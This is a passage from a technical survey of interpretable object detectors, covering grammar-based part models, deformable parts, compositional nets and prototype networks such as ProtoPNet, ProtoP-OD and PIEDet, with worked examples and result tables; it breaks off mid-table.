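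3. **Cut horizontally** after l rows: S(x, y, w, h) becomes S(x, y, w, l) and S(x, y + l, w, h − l).
4. **Choose:** apply rule 1, or rule 2 or 3 at any permitted value of l.

The result is an AND-OR graph that encodes every division the rules allow. Rule 1 gives a terminal node, which stands for one part. Rules 2 and 3 give AND nodes, which need both halves. Rule 4 gives an OR node, which needs only one of its options. Choosing one option at every OR node reached from the top produces a parse tree, whose terminal nodes form a layout of parts.

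The graph stays small because different divisions share nodes. A 5 by 5 grid contains only 225 rectangles, but the rules combine them into about 79 billion parse trees. Some layouts are impossible because every cut runs all the way across the piece it divides. On a 3 by 3 grid, for example, no sequence of cuts produces four two-cell parts arranged like a pinwheel around the centre cell.

### A 2 by 2 example

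A 2 by 2 grid has nine possible parts: four single cells, two rows, two columns and the whole. It also has nine parse trees. One leaves the region whole, four first cut it into rows, and four first cut it into columns. Each first cut gives four trees because each of the two resulting parts can stay whole or split. The nine trees produce eight distinct layouts, because the layout with four single cells can be reached by cutting into rows first or columns first.

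Suppose the proposal contains a bicycle seen from the side, with the handlebars in the top left cell, the saddle in the top right and the wheels along the bottom. In the 2019 version, a small network gives every possible part a value between 0 and 1. Let the values be 0.70 for the top left cell, 0.50 for the top right, 0.60 for the bottom left and 0.40 for the bottom right. The second column of the table gives the values of the larger parts.

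The scoring pass works from the smallest regions up. An AND node takes the mean score of its two halves, and an OR node takes the maximum score among its options.

| Region | Value as one part | Value if cut | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.30 | (0.70 + 0.50)/2 = 0.60 | Cut, 0.60 |
| Bottom row | 0.80 | (0.60 + 0.40)/2 = 0.50 | Keep whole, 0.80 |
| Left column | 0.60 | (0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65 | Cut, 0.65 |
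| Right column | 0.40 | (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45 | Cut, 0.45 |
| Whole region | 0.50 | Rows: (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70; columns: (0.65 + 0.45)/2 = 0.55 | Cut into rows, 0.70 |

The detector then reads the choices from the top down. It cuts the region into rows, splits the top row into the handlebars and the saddle, and keeps the bottom row whole as the pair of wheels.

On larger grids, taking the mean at every cut makes a tree's value depend partly on the order of its cuts, which the layout doesn't show. For example, three cells in a row with values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 score 0.60 if the first cut separates the first cell, but 0.45 if it separates the last, although both trees end in the same three parts.

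### From the parse tree to the class

Every possible part has its own learned feature maps, which Wu and Song limit to about 20 channels per part. Pooling these maps over the part's rectangle gives 20 numbers per part, or 180 for the nine parts in the example. Once the detector has chosen its tree, it sets the numbers for the six unused parts to zero. The remaining 60 can pass through another layer, whose output is used for both the class scores and the box.

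The 2017 version is simpler. Each part directly produces one score per class, AND nodes add the scores, and OR nodes take the maximum separately for each class. A region can therefore have different parse trees for bicycle and motorbike. The detector then divides each class's total by the number of parts in its tree. The box comes from a separate branch that doesn't use the tree, so the tree explains only the class.

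Adding scores first and dividing later can select a poor tree. Suppose a region scores 5 for "bicycle" as one part, and each of its halves scores 3. The halves add up to 6, so the detector cuts the region, but the final division by two leaves a score of 3, lower than the 5 for the whole region. With the MEAN operation in the 2019 version, the detector compares 5 with 3 and keeps the region whole.

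### Folding and unfolding

If the detector selected parse trees from the first training step, its choices would be almost random because its initial weights are random. These choices would tend to persist, since a maximum passes gradients back only to the option it selects. Parts in the selected trees would improve while the others stayed as they were. Deformable part models had a similar weakness, which is why they needed careful initialization.

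Wu and colleagues therefore train in two phases. In the "folding" phase of the 2017 version, OR nodes take the mean of their options, so every part receives gradients. In the "unfolding" phase, they take the maximum, so each node selects one option. Wu and Song's folding phase instead sends the features of all the parts directly to the head, and they usually give each phase half of the training epochs.

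### Accuracy and the three policies

Wu and Song also tried three policies for using the part values. The base policy multiplies each part's features by its value. The top-k policy keeps only the k parts with the highest values. Here k can be the number of grid cells, which for a 5 by 5 grid means keeping 25 of the 225 possible parts. The adversarial policy removes the top k parts.

Removing the best parts makes sense as a way to encourage exploration. Training reinforces any part that helps classification, so a detector that keeps only the best parts may settle early on a few that separate the classes well but mean nothing to a person. Removing them forces the detector to learn from the rest of the region.

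The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for PASCAL VOC 2007. The paper labels the COCO column only "Box AP", but values near 38 are consistent with AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Detector | VOC, 3 by 3 | VOC, 5 by 5 | VOC, 7 by 7 | COCO, 5 by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 81.9 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 38.2 |
| Top-k policy | 81.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial policy | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 38.0 |

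Faster R-CNN without the grammar scored 82.1 on VOC and 38.5 on COCO. The 2017 version was also close to its own baseline. On VOC 2007, 18 variants scored between 80.2 and 82.1, and the baseline scored 82.0. With a 5 by 5 grid, the 2017 version took about 1.3 seconds per image instead of 0.36, but Wu and colleagues had not optimised the code. Wu and Song report that their version is mostly about as fast as the baseline.

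The best versions lose little or no accuracy, and those with sparser explanations lose more. A reader who cares most about a short list of decisive parts would prefer the top-k policy, which loses 1.5 points on COCO. The parse trees that Wu and Song show for VOC come from adversarial models, which scored 81.4 to 81.7, rather than from the base model that matched Faster R-CNN.

### What a parse tree explains

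The parse tree is a built-in explanation because it limits what the final layers can use. In the bicycle example, they receive the features of three parts and zeros for the other six. Attention weights and gradient maps impose no comparable limit.

That restriction is weaker than it sounds. Every layout in the 2019 version covers the whole region, since cutting a rectangle never discards any of it. All eight layouts of the 2 by 2 grid contain all four cells. The tree therefore shows how the detector grouped the region, but the layout alone gives no indication that the handlebars mattered and the patch of road between the wheels didn't. (The 2017 version can start its tree from a smaller rectangle that covers most of the region, which helps with badly placed proposals.)

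The discarded parts also influence the result, because the network that assigns the values takes the features of all nine parts as input before the detector drops any. As with attention weights, the features at a part's position can describe pixels well outside that part.

A high value, such as the 0.80 for the wheels, also doesn't mean that a part distinguishes the object's class from others. The tree in the 2019 version can't show which parts do, because the detector computes one set of values per region and uses the same tree for every class.

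The 2017 version could do better. Suppose "bicycle" and "motorbike" lead to the same three-part layout. The handlebars, saddle and wheels score 4, 2 and 6 for "bicycle", an average of 4, and 1, 2 and 6 for "motorbike", an average of 3. The difference of 1 between the classes comes entirely from the handlebars. This explains exactly how the last step separated the two classes, but confirming that the handlebars' pixels were responsible would still require hiding them. Neither paper compares part scores between classes in this way.

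Wu and Song's evidence for interpretability consists of pictures. The parts are rectangles without names, so a viewer has to guess that one of them stands for a saddle. Wu and Song present their method as qualitative, acknowledge that its interpretability is hard to measure, and say that the "meaningfulness" of the graph learned on VOC is not easy to interpret. The experiments support the narrower claim that a detector can choose among billions of ways to divide each object and remain about as accurate.

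### The loss that they left for later

No term in the training loss rewards a meaningful tree. Both papers leave an "interpretability-sensitive" loss to future work, and Wu and Song outline two terms for it without giving formulas.

For each image, the detector should concentrate on one layout, or very few, that cover the regions important for the label. These regions may include context and needn't be connected. The detector should choose the same layout for altered copies of the image, and most images in a class should share a small number of layouts.

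Entropy offers one way to write both terms down. Let p(ℓ|x) be the probability that the detector gives to layout ℓ for image x, for instance by applying a softmax to the values of the layouts, and let p_c(ℓ) be the average of these probabilities over the images of class c. Then

sparsity loss = average over x of −Σ_ℓ p(ℓ|x) log₂ p(ℓ|x)

stability loss = −Σ_ℓ p_c(ℓ) log₂ p_c(ℓ)

A 2 by 2 grid has eight layouts, so each loss ranges from 0, when one layout has all the probability, to 3, when all eight are equally likely. A class that uses one layout for side views and another for front views, equally often, has a stability loss of 1.

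Under these formulas, a detector that never cuts any region has a loss of 0 on both terms, and its layouts are identical for altered copies of an image, but it explains nothing. It also meets Wu and Song's requirement that the layout cover the important regions, because an uncut region covers them all. Neither term compares a class with its rivals, so bicycles and motorbikes could share one perfectly stable layout. To reward parts that distinguish classes, the loss would need a third term, such as the contrastive effect of each part against the nearest rival class.

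### Movable parts

Mordan, Thome and colleagues returned to movable parts in *End-to-End Learning of Latent Deformable Part-based Representations for Object Detection*. Their detector, DP-FCN, divides each proposal into a 7 by 7 grid and treats each cell as a part. For each class, a part moves to the nearby position where its score minus 0.3 times the squared distance moved is highest. DP-FCN2.0 also encourages neighbouring parts to move together and uses their movements to correct the box.

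Unlike the grammar, DP-FCN2.0 raised accuracy. On VOC 2007, the baseline, R-FCN, which the 2017 grammar also built on, scored 74.1 mAP at an IoU of 0.5 and 39.4 at 0.75. DP-FCN2.0 scored 76.5 and 45.3, though it took about three times as long per image. Moving the parts without correcting the box raised the score at 0.5 but lowered the score at 0.75 to 38.8, because the detector then lost information about the original region's position.

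The distance penalty keeps parts from moving too far during each prediction. It is not meant to make them interpretable, and the training loss contains no term for meaningful parts. Mordan and colleagues caution that interpreting the parts as semantic parts is "not systematic", especially since they are smaller than the parts in older part models. They also argue that hand-defined parts can be more interpretable but are probably worse for detection, because people may not choose the most discriminative ones.

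### Parts that can be hidden

Objects in street scenes often hide one another, and a detector that represents an object's parts might recognise it from the ones still visible. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) built detectors called CompositionalNets for this purpose. They describe the model as a simple two-layer AND-OR graph. Its AND nodes combine parts into an object seen from one viewpoint, and its OR node picks the viewpoint.

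The model has a dictionary of learned vectors, each of which tends to match a recurring pattern such as the top of a bicycle wheel. For every class, viewpoint and position, it stores how likely each pattern is. It also has several models of occluders, learned from images without any of the target objects. At each position i, the object model gives the features a log-likelihood E_i and the best occluder model gives them O_i. The score for one viewpoint is

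s = Σ_i max(E_i, O_i)

Suppose a car covers three positions, a person hides the third, and E is −1, −1 and −6. The object model alone would score −8. If O is −3 everywhere, the total is −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, because the hidden wheel now lowers the score by 3 instead of 6. The positions where O_i is greater than E_i form a map of what the model treats as hidden, and the same comparison determines the score.

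*Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) separates the object from its context, and the longer paper by Kortylewski and colleagues tests the effect. A number ω sets the weight of the context, from 0 for none to 0.5 for equal weight with the object. These are average precision scores at an IoU of 0.5 for vehicles in COCO photographs:

| Detector | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
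|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with pasted occluders | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0.5 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0.2 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0 | 89.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 |

The engineer controls how much context the detector uses directly by setting ω, whereas a heat-map loss can only encourage a detector to use less. Some context helped when much of the vehicle was hidden, but too much hurt performance. However, the test covers only vehicles and uses an old backbone, and the hardest group has only 73 images.

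CompositionalNets have a kind of joint objective. Besides the losses for class and position, training includes a generative term that trains the dictionary and the object models to make the observed features likely. Kortylewski and colleagues tested such terms in the classifier version. Without them, accuracy on fully visible vehicles barely changed (99.5% against 99.7%), but average accuracy across all levels of occlusion fell from 94.1% to 84.4%. The added terms clearly improved recognition of occluded vehicles, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on a heat map.

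The generative term favours typical parts, because it rewards patterns that occur often, whether or not a rival class also has them. This is probably why the term helps under occlusion. When the one part that distinguishes two classes is hidden, the model has to rely on the others.

Kortylewski and colleagues also tested interpretability with measurements as well as pictures. They compared the maps of hidden regions with the true outlines of the occluders and found the maps accurate. They also compared the learned patterns with human labels for parts, and more of these patterns matched vehicle parts than did the ordinary features beneath them. Both tests measure agreement with a person's view of the image, not whether removing a part changes the predicted class.

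Kortylewski and colleagues found that the classifiers that recognised partly hidden vehicles best were not the ones that located the occluders best, which complicates the case for built-in explanations. They suggest that a strong backbone already produces similar features whether or not an object is partly hidden, which leaves the part model little to detect. If so, the backbone helps recognise hidden objects in a way that the map of hidden regions doesn't show.

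### Grammars elsewhere, and work since 2025

*Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning* (2016) builds an AND-OR graph on top of an already trained network to locate parts in images cropped to a single object. *AOGNets* (Li, Song and Wu, 2017) moves the grammar into the backbone, where building blocks split a feature map's channels into groups and combine them like words in a sentence. Li and colleagues report that AOGNets scored highest among the networks they compared on a test of how well individual units match human concepts. However, its "parts" are groups of channels and don't show the user how the object is laid out.

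Some recent work on parts concerns tasks other than detection. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) assembles objects from neighbouring parts that recur together across images, a rule that might also join a surfboard to its rider. *Dictionary-based Framework for Interpretable and Consistent Object Parsing* (2025) outlines parts in images and reports an average IoU of 67.8% on PartImageNet, compared with 65.8% for an earlier method with the same backbone. *DisParQ* (2026) learns part concepts without labels and tests them by retrieval. Given a bird's head, for example, the method should find heads in other photographs. These scores measure how accurate or consistent the parts are, but not how distinctive they are.

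Neither DP-FCN nor CompositionalNets adopted the loss that Wu and Song proposed. The most similar loss in recent work is the "compositional loss" in *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025), which outlines parts named in a text prompt. This loss combines the predictions for an object's parts and penalises any mismatch with the prediction for the whole object. It discourages predicting a wheel where there is no vehicle, but it doesn't limit the number of layouts or favour parts that distinguish one class from another.

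## Classifying by similarity to learned prototypes

The interpretable R-CNN marks parts with rectangles but doesn't name them. Prototype methods give the viewer something to compare the parts with. They score an image by how closely its features match a set of prototypes, which can represent whole classes or typical parts. If each prototype has a picture, the explanation takes the form "this part of the image looks like that example".

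### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind VPS, introduced the image classifier ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Most later part-prototype models build on ProtoPNet.

A backbone turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all. For each prototype, it finds the closest of the 49 feature vectors and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score:

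similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give similarities of 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7.

A species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one of the species' prototypes, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to another. With weights of 1, the head and wing add about 10.9 to the woodpecker's score. ProtoPNet scores every other species the same way and predicts the species with the highest score.

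Because the score is a sum, a user can compare rival species part by part. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, that species' head prototype had a similarity of 3.954, while that of the similar Brewer's sparrow had 1.447. If both are weighted equally, the difference of about 2.5 favours the correct species. This suggests that the head distinguishes the two species, but the hiding test is still needed.

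### The cluster and separation losses

ProtoPNet has a joint objective with two added terms:

L = classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Clst = average over images of the smallest d² to a prototype of the image's own class

Sep = −(average over images of the smallest d² to a prototype of any other class)

The cluster loss, Clst, is low when every image has at least one feature vector near a prototype of its own class. The separation loss, Sep, is low when no feature vector is near a prototype of another class. Suppose the smallest squared distance from an image's feature vectors to a prototype is 0.2 for its own class and 0.5 for the other classes. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.08, the cluster term adds 0.16 to the loss and the separation term subtracts 0.04.

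The grammar detectors had no term that compared a class with its rivals, and the separation loss partly fills this gap. If a "bicycle" prototype stood for a wheel, photographs of motorbikes would contain a close match and the loss would rise. Training can lower the loss by moving the prototype to the pedals, which is what a designer would want. But it can also change the backbone so that bicycle wheels and motorbike wheels get different feature vectors. Each vector depends on a large area of the image, so the difference might come from a nearby engine while the explanation still shows a wheel.

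After this stage, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the closest feature vector from the training photographs of its class. This step, called projection, ties every prototype to a real patch that a user can view. A final stage adjusts only the weights of the sum. It pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the model rarely assigns a bird to one species merely because it doesn't resemble another.

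Projection changes the prototypes, so it could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this for a model whose weights are 1 for a class's own prototypes and 0 for all others. If projection moves the prototypes only a little relative to their distance from the image's features, with a number δ between 0 and 1 setting how much, then the right class loses at most

Δ = m · log( (1 + δ)(2 − δ) )

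and no wrong class gains more than Δ, where m is the number of prototypes per class. A correct prediction survives if it leads by at least 2Δ. But (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must be more than 13.8, however little the prototypes move. The theorem therefore covers only confident predictions. It also says nothing about whether a person would find the patches similar.

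ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%, depending on the backbone. It was more accurate than the ordinary network with VGG-16 (76.1% against 74.6%) but less accurate with ResNet-152 (78.0% against 81.5%). Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8%, but with three times as many prototypes to read. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues later found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2024) that the published code used accuracy on the test images to guide training, so ProtoPNet's figures may be slightly too high.

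### ProtoP-OD: prototypes in the middle of a detector

ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype in the whole image. That works for a photograph of one bird, but it would reduce forty seals on a beach to a single score. Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoP-OD*, therefore placed the prototypes earlier in the network, where later layers can still use their positions. They inserted a "prototype neck" between the backbone and the transformer of Deformable-DETR. At each location on the feature map, the neck works as follows:

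1. Two small layers adapt the backbone's feature vector.
2. The neck takes the inner product of the result with each of 300 prototypes.
3. A softmax turns the 300 results into shares that add up to 1.
4. Another layer converts the shares into a vector of 256 numbers for the transformer.

The transformer receives information about the image only through these shares, so the prototype maps are a built-in explanation. How much they explain depends on how much information the shares can carry. With a softmax, 300 freely varying shares can carry about as much as the 256 numbers that follow, so the neck barely restricts the information passing through it. A viewer sees an image coloured by its strongest prototypes, but the strongest one at each location holds only 34% of the total on average, and the transformer also receives the other 66%.

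Rath-Manakidis and colleagues tried two stricter versions. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, sets most of the shares to exactly zero. Argmax keeps only the strongest prototype, so the transformer receives only the identity of one of 300 prototypes from each location, about 8 bits of information. Argmax has no useful gradient, so training skips it on the backward pass and scales the gradients down by a factor of about 100. The softmax version also uses argmax for a few training images, up to 5% by the end, which is meant to concentrate the important information in the strongest prototype.

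### The alignment loss and its cost

Before training, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues assign every prototype to a class. Most classes get three or four, and "person" gets seven. The alignment loss then rewards prototypes for being active on objects of their own class:

alignment loss = average over objects of −log( 0.001 + Σ_x g(x) · M(x) )

M(x) is the combined share of the correct class's prototypes at location x. The weights g(x) follow a Gaussian centred on the object's box and sum to 1. For a bicycle, the loss is 1.60 if the weighted average of M(x) is 20%, and 0.22 if it is 80%.

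The formula doesn't require the prototypes of a class to represent different parts, but some specialised anyway. In the published examples, one "person" prototype covers heads, another bodies and a third the space between people. One "book" prototype responds to upright books and another to books lying on their sides. The prototypes for gaps probably help the detector separate neighbours, which a list of body parts would not have revealed. Other prototypes remained unused or seemed to duplicate each other. The bump also extends past the edges of objects, so prototypes of common classes end up representing background.

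The table gives results on COCO, with mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The last column gives the share of prototype activity at the decoder's attended locations that belongs to prototypes of the wrong class.

| Version | mAP | Active prototypes per location | Share of the strongest | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prototype neck | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| Softmax, no alignment loss | 38.3 | 300 | 11% | 97% |
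| Softmax | 38.0 | 300 | 34% | 21% |
| Softmax, strong alignment loss | 35.8 | 300 | 48% | 14% |
| Sparsemax | 36.7 | 8.5 | 37% | 23% |
| Argmax | 33.3 | 1 | 100% | 28% |

The alignment loss lowers performance by only 0.3 points and turns maps with no relation to the classes into maps that mostly match them. Making a map show everything the transformer receives lowers performance by 6.7 points. *Explainable Object Detection Using Prototypical Features*, the project page from the group's institute in Bochum (INI), describes a slight trade-off in performance, which is fair for the softmax version but not for argmax.

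The neck doesn't make the layers on either side of it any less opaque. To explain one detection, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues multiply the prototype maps by the decoder's attention, so the explanation is subject to the same doubts about whether attention shows the evidence. The most direct test would be to delete a prototype from the maps and rerun the rest of the detector, but they leave this to future work. If removing the "head" prototype made a person detection disappear, that would show the prototype mattered, whatever the attention weights were.

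### PIEDet: one prototype per class and scale

*PIEDet* puts its prototypes at the end of the network, in the part of a one-stage detector that scores the classes. The detector is based on YOLOv8, which makes predictions on three feature maps, with a fine grid for small objects and coarser grids for larger ones. Each scale has one prototype for every class and one for the background. For a feature vector z and the prototype p_k of class k, rescaled to length 1, the score is

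S_k = σ( z · p_k + b_k )

where b_k is a learned bias and σ is the logistic function. If the inner product is 3 and the bias is −2, the score is σ(1) = 0.73.

This is very close to what one-stage detectors already do. Their last layer usually multiplies the feature vector by a learned weight vector for each class, adds a bias and applies the same function. PIEDet fixes the length of that weight vector and adds losses that shape it. The inner product isn't a pure measure of similarity, because the length of z can vary. A feature vector of length 2 that points exactly along the prototype scores 2 before the bias, while one of length 10 that points 60 degrees away scores 5. Because PIEDet has no projection step, it can't show a training patch beside the object, so the user gets a map of where the class score is high.

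### PIEDet's two added losses

The first loss keeps the prototypes of different classes apart. At each scale, it treats the prototypes as the rows of a matrix and computes the singular values s₁, s₂, …, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along its main directions:

singular-value loss = Σ_k |s_k − 1|

Two prototypes of length 1 with a cosine of c between them have singular values of √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). For c = 0.8 these are 1.34 and 0.45, and the loss is 0.34 + 0.55 = 0.89. If the prototypes are at right angles, both values are 1 and the loss is 0.

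Orthogonal prototypes let the evidence for two classes vary independently, but the same part of an object can still count as evidence for both. A wheel could produce the feature vector 3p₁ + 3p₂, which scores 3 for "bicycle" and 3 for "motorbike" before the biases are added. Subtracting one class's raw scores from the other's would cancel the wheel's contribution, but PIEDet displays each class separately.

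The region-matching loss trains the prototypes to respond inside the annotated boxes. A location gets the label 1 for class k if it lies inside a box of that class and at least half a grid step from every edge. Locations outside all objects get the label 1 for the background. The loss doesn't compare these labels with S_k, however. It uses a modified response,

R_k = σ( z · q_k ), with q_k = Πp_k / (p_kᵀ Πp_k)

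where Π removes whatever p_k has in common with all the other prototypes. The loss is then the usual cross-entropy, averaged over classes and locations:

region-matching loss = −average of [ Y_k log R_k + (1 − Y_k) log(1 − R_k) ]

In the earlier example of two prototypes with a cosine of 0.8, a feature vector identical to the motorbike prototype has an inner product of 0.8 with the bicycle prototype but 0 with its modified version. A feature vector identical to the bicycle prototype has an inner product of 1 with both.

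PIEDet also limits the size of the objects each grid learns from. The finest grid learns from objects up to 32 pixels wide and high, the middle grid from objects up to 128 pixels, and the coarsest grid from objects up to the height of the image.

### Detection accuracy

The main tests use photographs with poor light (ExDark), real haze (RTTS) or artificial fog (VOC2012-FOG). The table shows what each addition contributed to mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

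| Additions to YOLOv8 | ExDark | RTTS | VOC2012-FOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 74.6 | 58.9 |
| Region matching | 58.6 | 74.0 | 59.5 |
| Singular-value loss | 66.5 | 73.9 | 62.8 |
| Singular-value loss and region matching | 64.9 | 74.2 | 62.2 |
| Region matching with size limits | 65.1 | 75.4 | 60.3 |
| All three | 69.1 | 76.0 | 63.7 |

The full detector gains 4.7 points on ExDark. Averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, the gain is 3.5 points (from 39.7 to 43.2), compared with about 1 point for EIVE's loss on the same dataset. mAP at 0.5 also rose from 62.3 to 66.3 on the clear VOC2012 photographs, so the improvement isn't limited to bad weather. PIEDet is also slightly faster than YOLOv8, at 137 images per second against 133.

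Yet region matching by itself lowers accuracy on ExDark by 5.8 points. Without the size limits, it trains the fine grid to recognise objects much too large for it, which probably explains the drop. The form of the other loss also matters. Replacing the singular-value loss with a penalty on the cosine between pairs of prototypes gave a score of 62.9 on ExDark, lower than with no additions. So the results support this combination more than the general idea that prototypes improve detection. The gain on RTTS is also small for a test set of 433 images, on which plain YOLOv8 scores 74.4 in one of PIEDet's tables and 74.6 in another.

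### PIEDet's maps against post-hoc maps

To draw a map for one class, PIEDet enlarges the class scores from the three grids to the size of the image, averages them and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The detector has already computed the scores, so the map needs no backward pass or masked images. The table compares PIEDet with ODAM, the strongest post-hoc method in most of these tests.

| Dataset and method | Insertion, class (higher is better) | Deletion, class (lower is better) | Pointing game | Energy in box | Memory (MB) |
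|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark, ODAM | 0.191 | 0.357 | 41% | 36% | 9,353 |
| ExDark, PIEDet | 0.162 | 0.379 | 40% | 40% | 999 |
| RTTS, ODAM | 0.090 | 0.271 | 18% | 17% | 9,345 |
| RTTS, PIEDet | 0.101 | 0.279 | 16% | 18% | 996 |
| VOC2012-FOG, ODAM | 0.300 | 0.384 | 66% | 55% | 8,705 |
| VOC2012-FOG, PIEDet | 0.307 | 0.406 | 69% | 66% | 839 |

PIEDet's clearest advantage over ODAM is that it uses less memory and time. It needs about a tenth of the memory, and it explained the ExDark test images in 1,314 seconds, compared with 2,044 for ODAM. ODAM's explanations are more faithful on ExDark, as measured by both insertion and deletion. On the other two datasets, PIEDet scores better on insertion but worse on deletion, as EIVE did against D-RISE on street scenes.

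Insertion and deletion scoring favours PIEDet over ODAM because it uses one map per class and averages the changes over all the objects of that class in the image, so ODAM gains nothing from its ability to tell one object from its neighbours. Training on box regions should also raise PIEDet's localisation scores, regardless of what the detector relies on. Even so, its energy score on ExDark is no better than Score-CAM's, a post-hoc method not trained on boxes, and D-RISE scores higher than PIEDet in the pointing game on all three datasets.

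There is no comparison with a map of YOLOv8's class scores, which are computed in almost the same way. If that map did as well on insertion and deletion, the prototypes would have improved the detector without improving its explanations.

### What PIEDet's map leaves out

PIEDet produces one map per class, so forty seals in an image share a map. The map doesn't identify parts, because PIEDet uses a single prototype for the whole class at each scale. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, distinguishes part-based prototypes from implicit ones, which provide a similarity score but need not have a meaning that a person can recognise. PIEDet's prototypes are implicit. If the map highlights a cup's handle, the "cup" score is high there, but this doesn't show that the detector recognised a handle.

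Averaging over the three grids can also make the map misrepresent the detections it is supposed to explain, because each box gets its class score from one location on one grid. Suppose an image contains a car 300 pixels across and another 100 pixels across, and the detector gives both a score of 0.9. Under the size limits, the large car trains only the coarsest grid, while the small car trains both the coarsest and the middle grids. If a grid responds with 0.9 to cars of a size it was trained on and 0.05 to others, the average is 0.33 for the large car and 0.62 for the small one. The map makes the small car look nearly twice as important, although both have the same detection score.

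The region-matching loss uses the modified response, so it doesn't act directly on the scores in the map. The modified and displayed responses agree, apart from the bias, when the prototypes all have length 1 and are exactly at right angles to each other. The singular-value loss pushes the prototypes towards this arrangement, but it competes with the detection loss and needn't reach zero. Until it does, a feature vector that resembles a motorbike can satisfy the region-matching loss for "bicycle" and still produce high scores in the bicycle map.

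Even if the two matched perfectly, the boat problem would remain, because the class score at the hull can depend on the surrounding water. The region-matching loss trains that score to be high on the hull and low on the water. A detector that recognises boats by water could therefore produce a map that highlights the hull and not the water, even though every value in the map is a score the detector computed.

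### Several prototypes for one part

Part prototypes represent parts of objects, which PIEDet does not, but they have their own problems, and nearly all the evidence about these comes from classifiers. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that part-prototype models mostly label images that have a single class. They also report that training the same model twice can produce quite different prototypes, and that researchers have no agreed way to judge the explanations.

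A common complaint about learned prototypes is that they are redundant. Zhu and colleagues show a ProtoPNet explanation in which three of the four most active prototypes fall on overlapping regions near a bird's wing, and none cover the legs or tail. They address this by clustering the feature vectors of each class into groups of about equal size and using each group's average as a prototype, so that most of the prototypes can no longer fall on the wing. But because they cluster each class separately, the method finds parts that are typical of a class rather than parts that distinguish it from other classes.

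*Diverse by Design* (Lin, 2026) still lists redundant prototypes among the main weaknesses of these models. Lin ties each prototype to its own attention head instead of penalizing overlap, and reports 81.69% accuracy on the bird photographs.

### Similarity that people cannot see

A "this looks like that" explanation is useful only if the network's measure of similarity agrees with the user's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the two may differ. They chose a prototype of a bird's head, which ProtoPNet correctly matched to the head in a test photograph. They then added noise to the photograph that was too faint for a person to notice, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 256 levels. ProtoPNet still identified the species correctly, but it matched the head prototype more strongly to the bird's stomach.

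In a larger test, attempts to move any of the five strongest prototypes to a wrong place succeeded for 99.5% of images with one backbone and 93.0% with another. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first backbone and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment may worry engineers more if they don't expect an attacker. They heavily JPEG-compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen when images come from several sources. One ProtoPNet was 80.2% accurate on test images compressed in the same way and 44.8% accurate on the originals. It had learned to use compression artefacts, yet its explanations showed pairs of similar-looking bird parts. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, raised accuracy on the originals to 76.3%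 and made the similarity scores steadier.

That fix requires someone to suspect compression. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) takes a more general approach by explaining the learned prototypes themselves. Changing an image's colours in a controlled way, for example, can show whether a prototype depends on colour. Other models address the problem in their design or training. PIP-Net trains its prototypes to respond alike to two altered copies of an image, and LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture. Each approach covers only the properties that its designers chose to vary or separate, and few would have thought to include compression.

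### Maps finer than the features behind them

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. Carmichael and colleagues point out that this box corresponds poorly to the part of the image the network used. In most backbones tested with such models, every feature vector depends on the entire image. VGG-19 had the lowest average they found, with each vector depending on about 70% of the image. Smooth enlargement makes the problem harder to notice because it gives a coarse grid the appearance of pixel-level detail.

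Their own model, PixPNet, changes both the map and the network. It computes exactly which pixels can influence each feature vector and spreads the similarity score over that whole area. It also uses shallower backbones, in which the area is smaller. These are results on uncropped bird photographs:

| Backbone | Average share of the image behind each feature vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, shortened | 9.7% | 75.3% |
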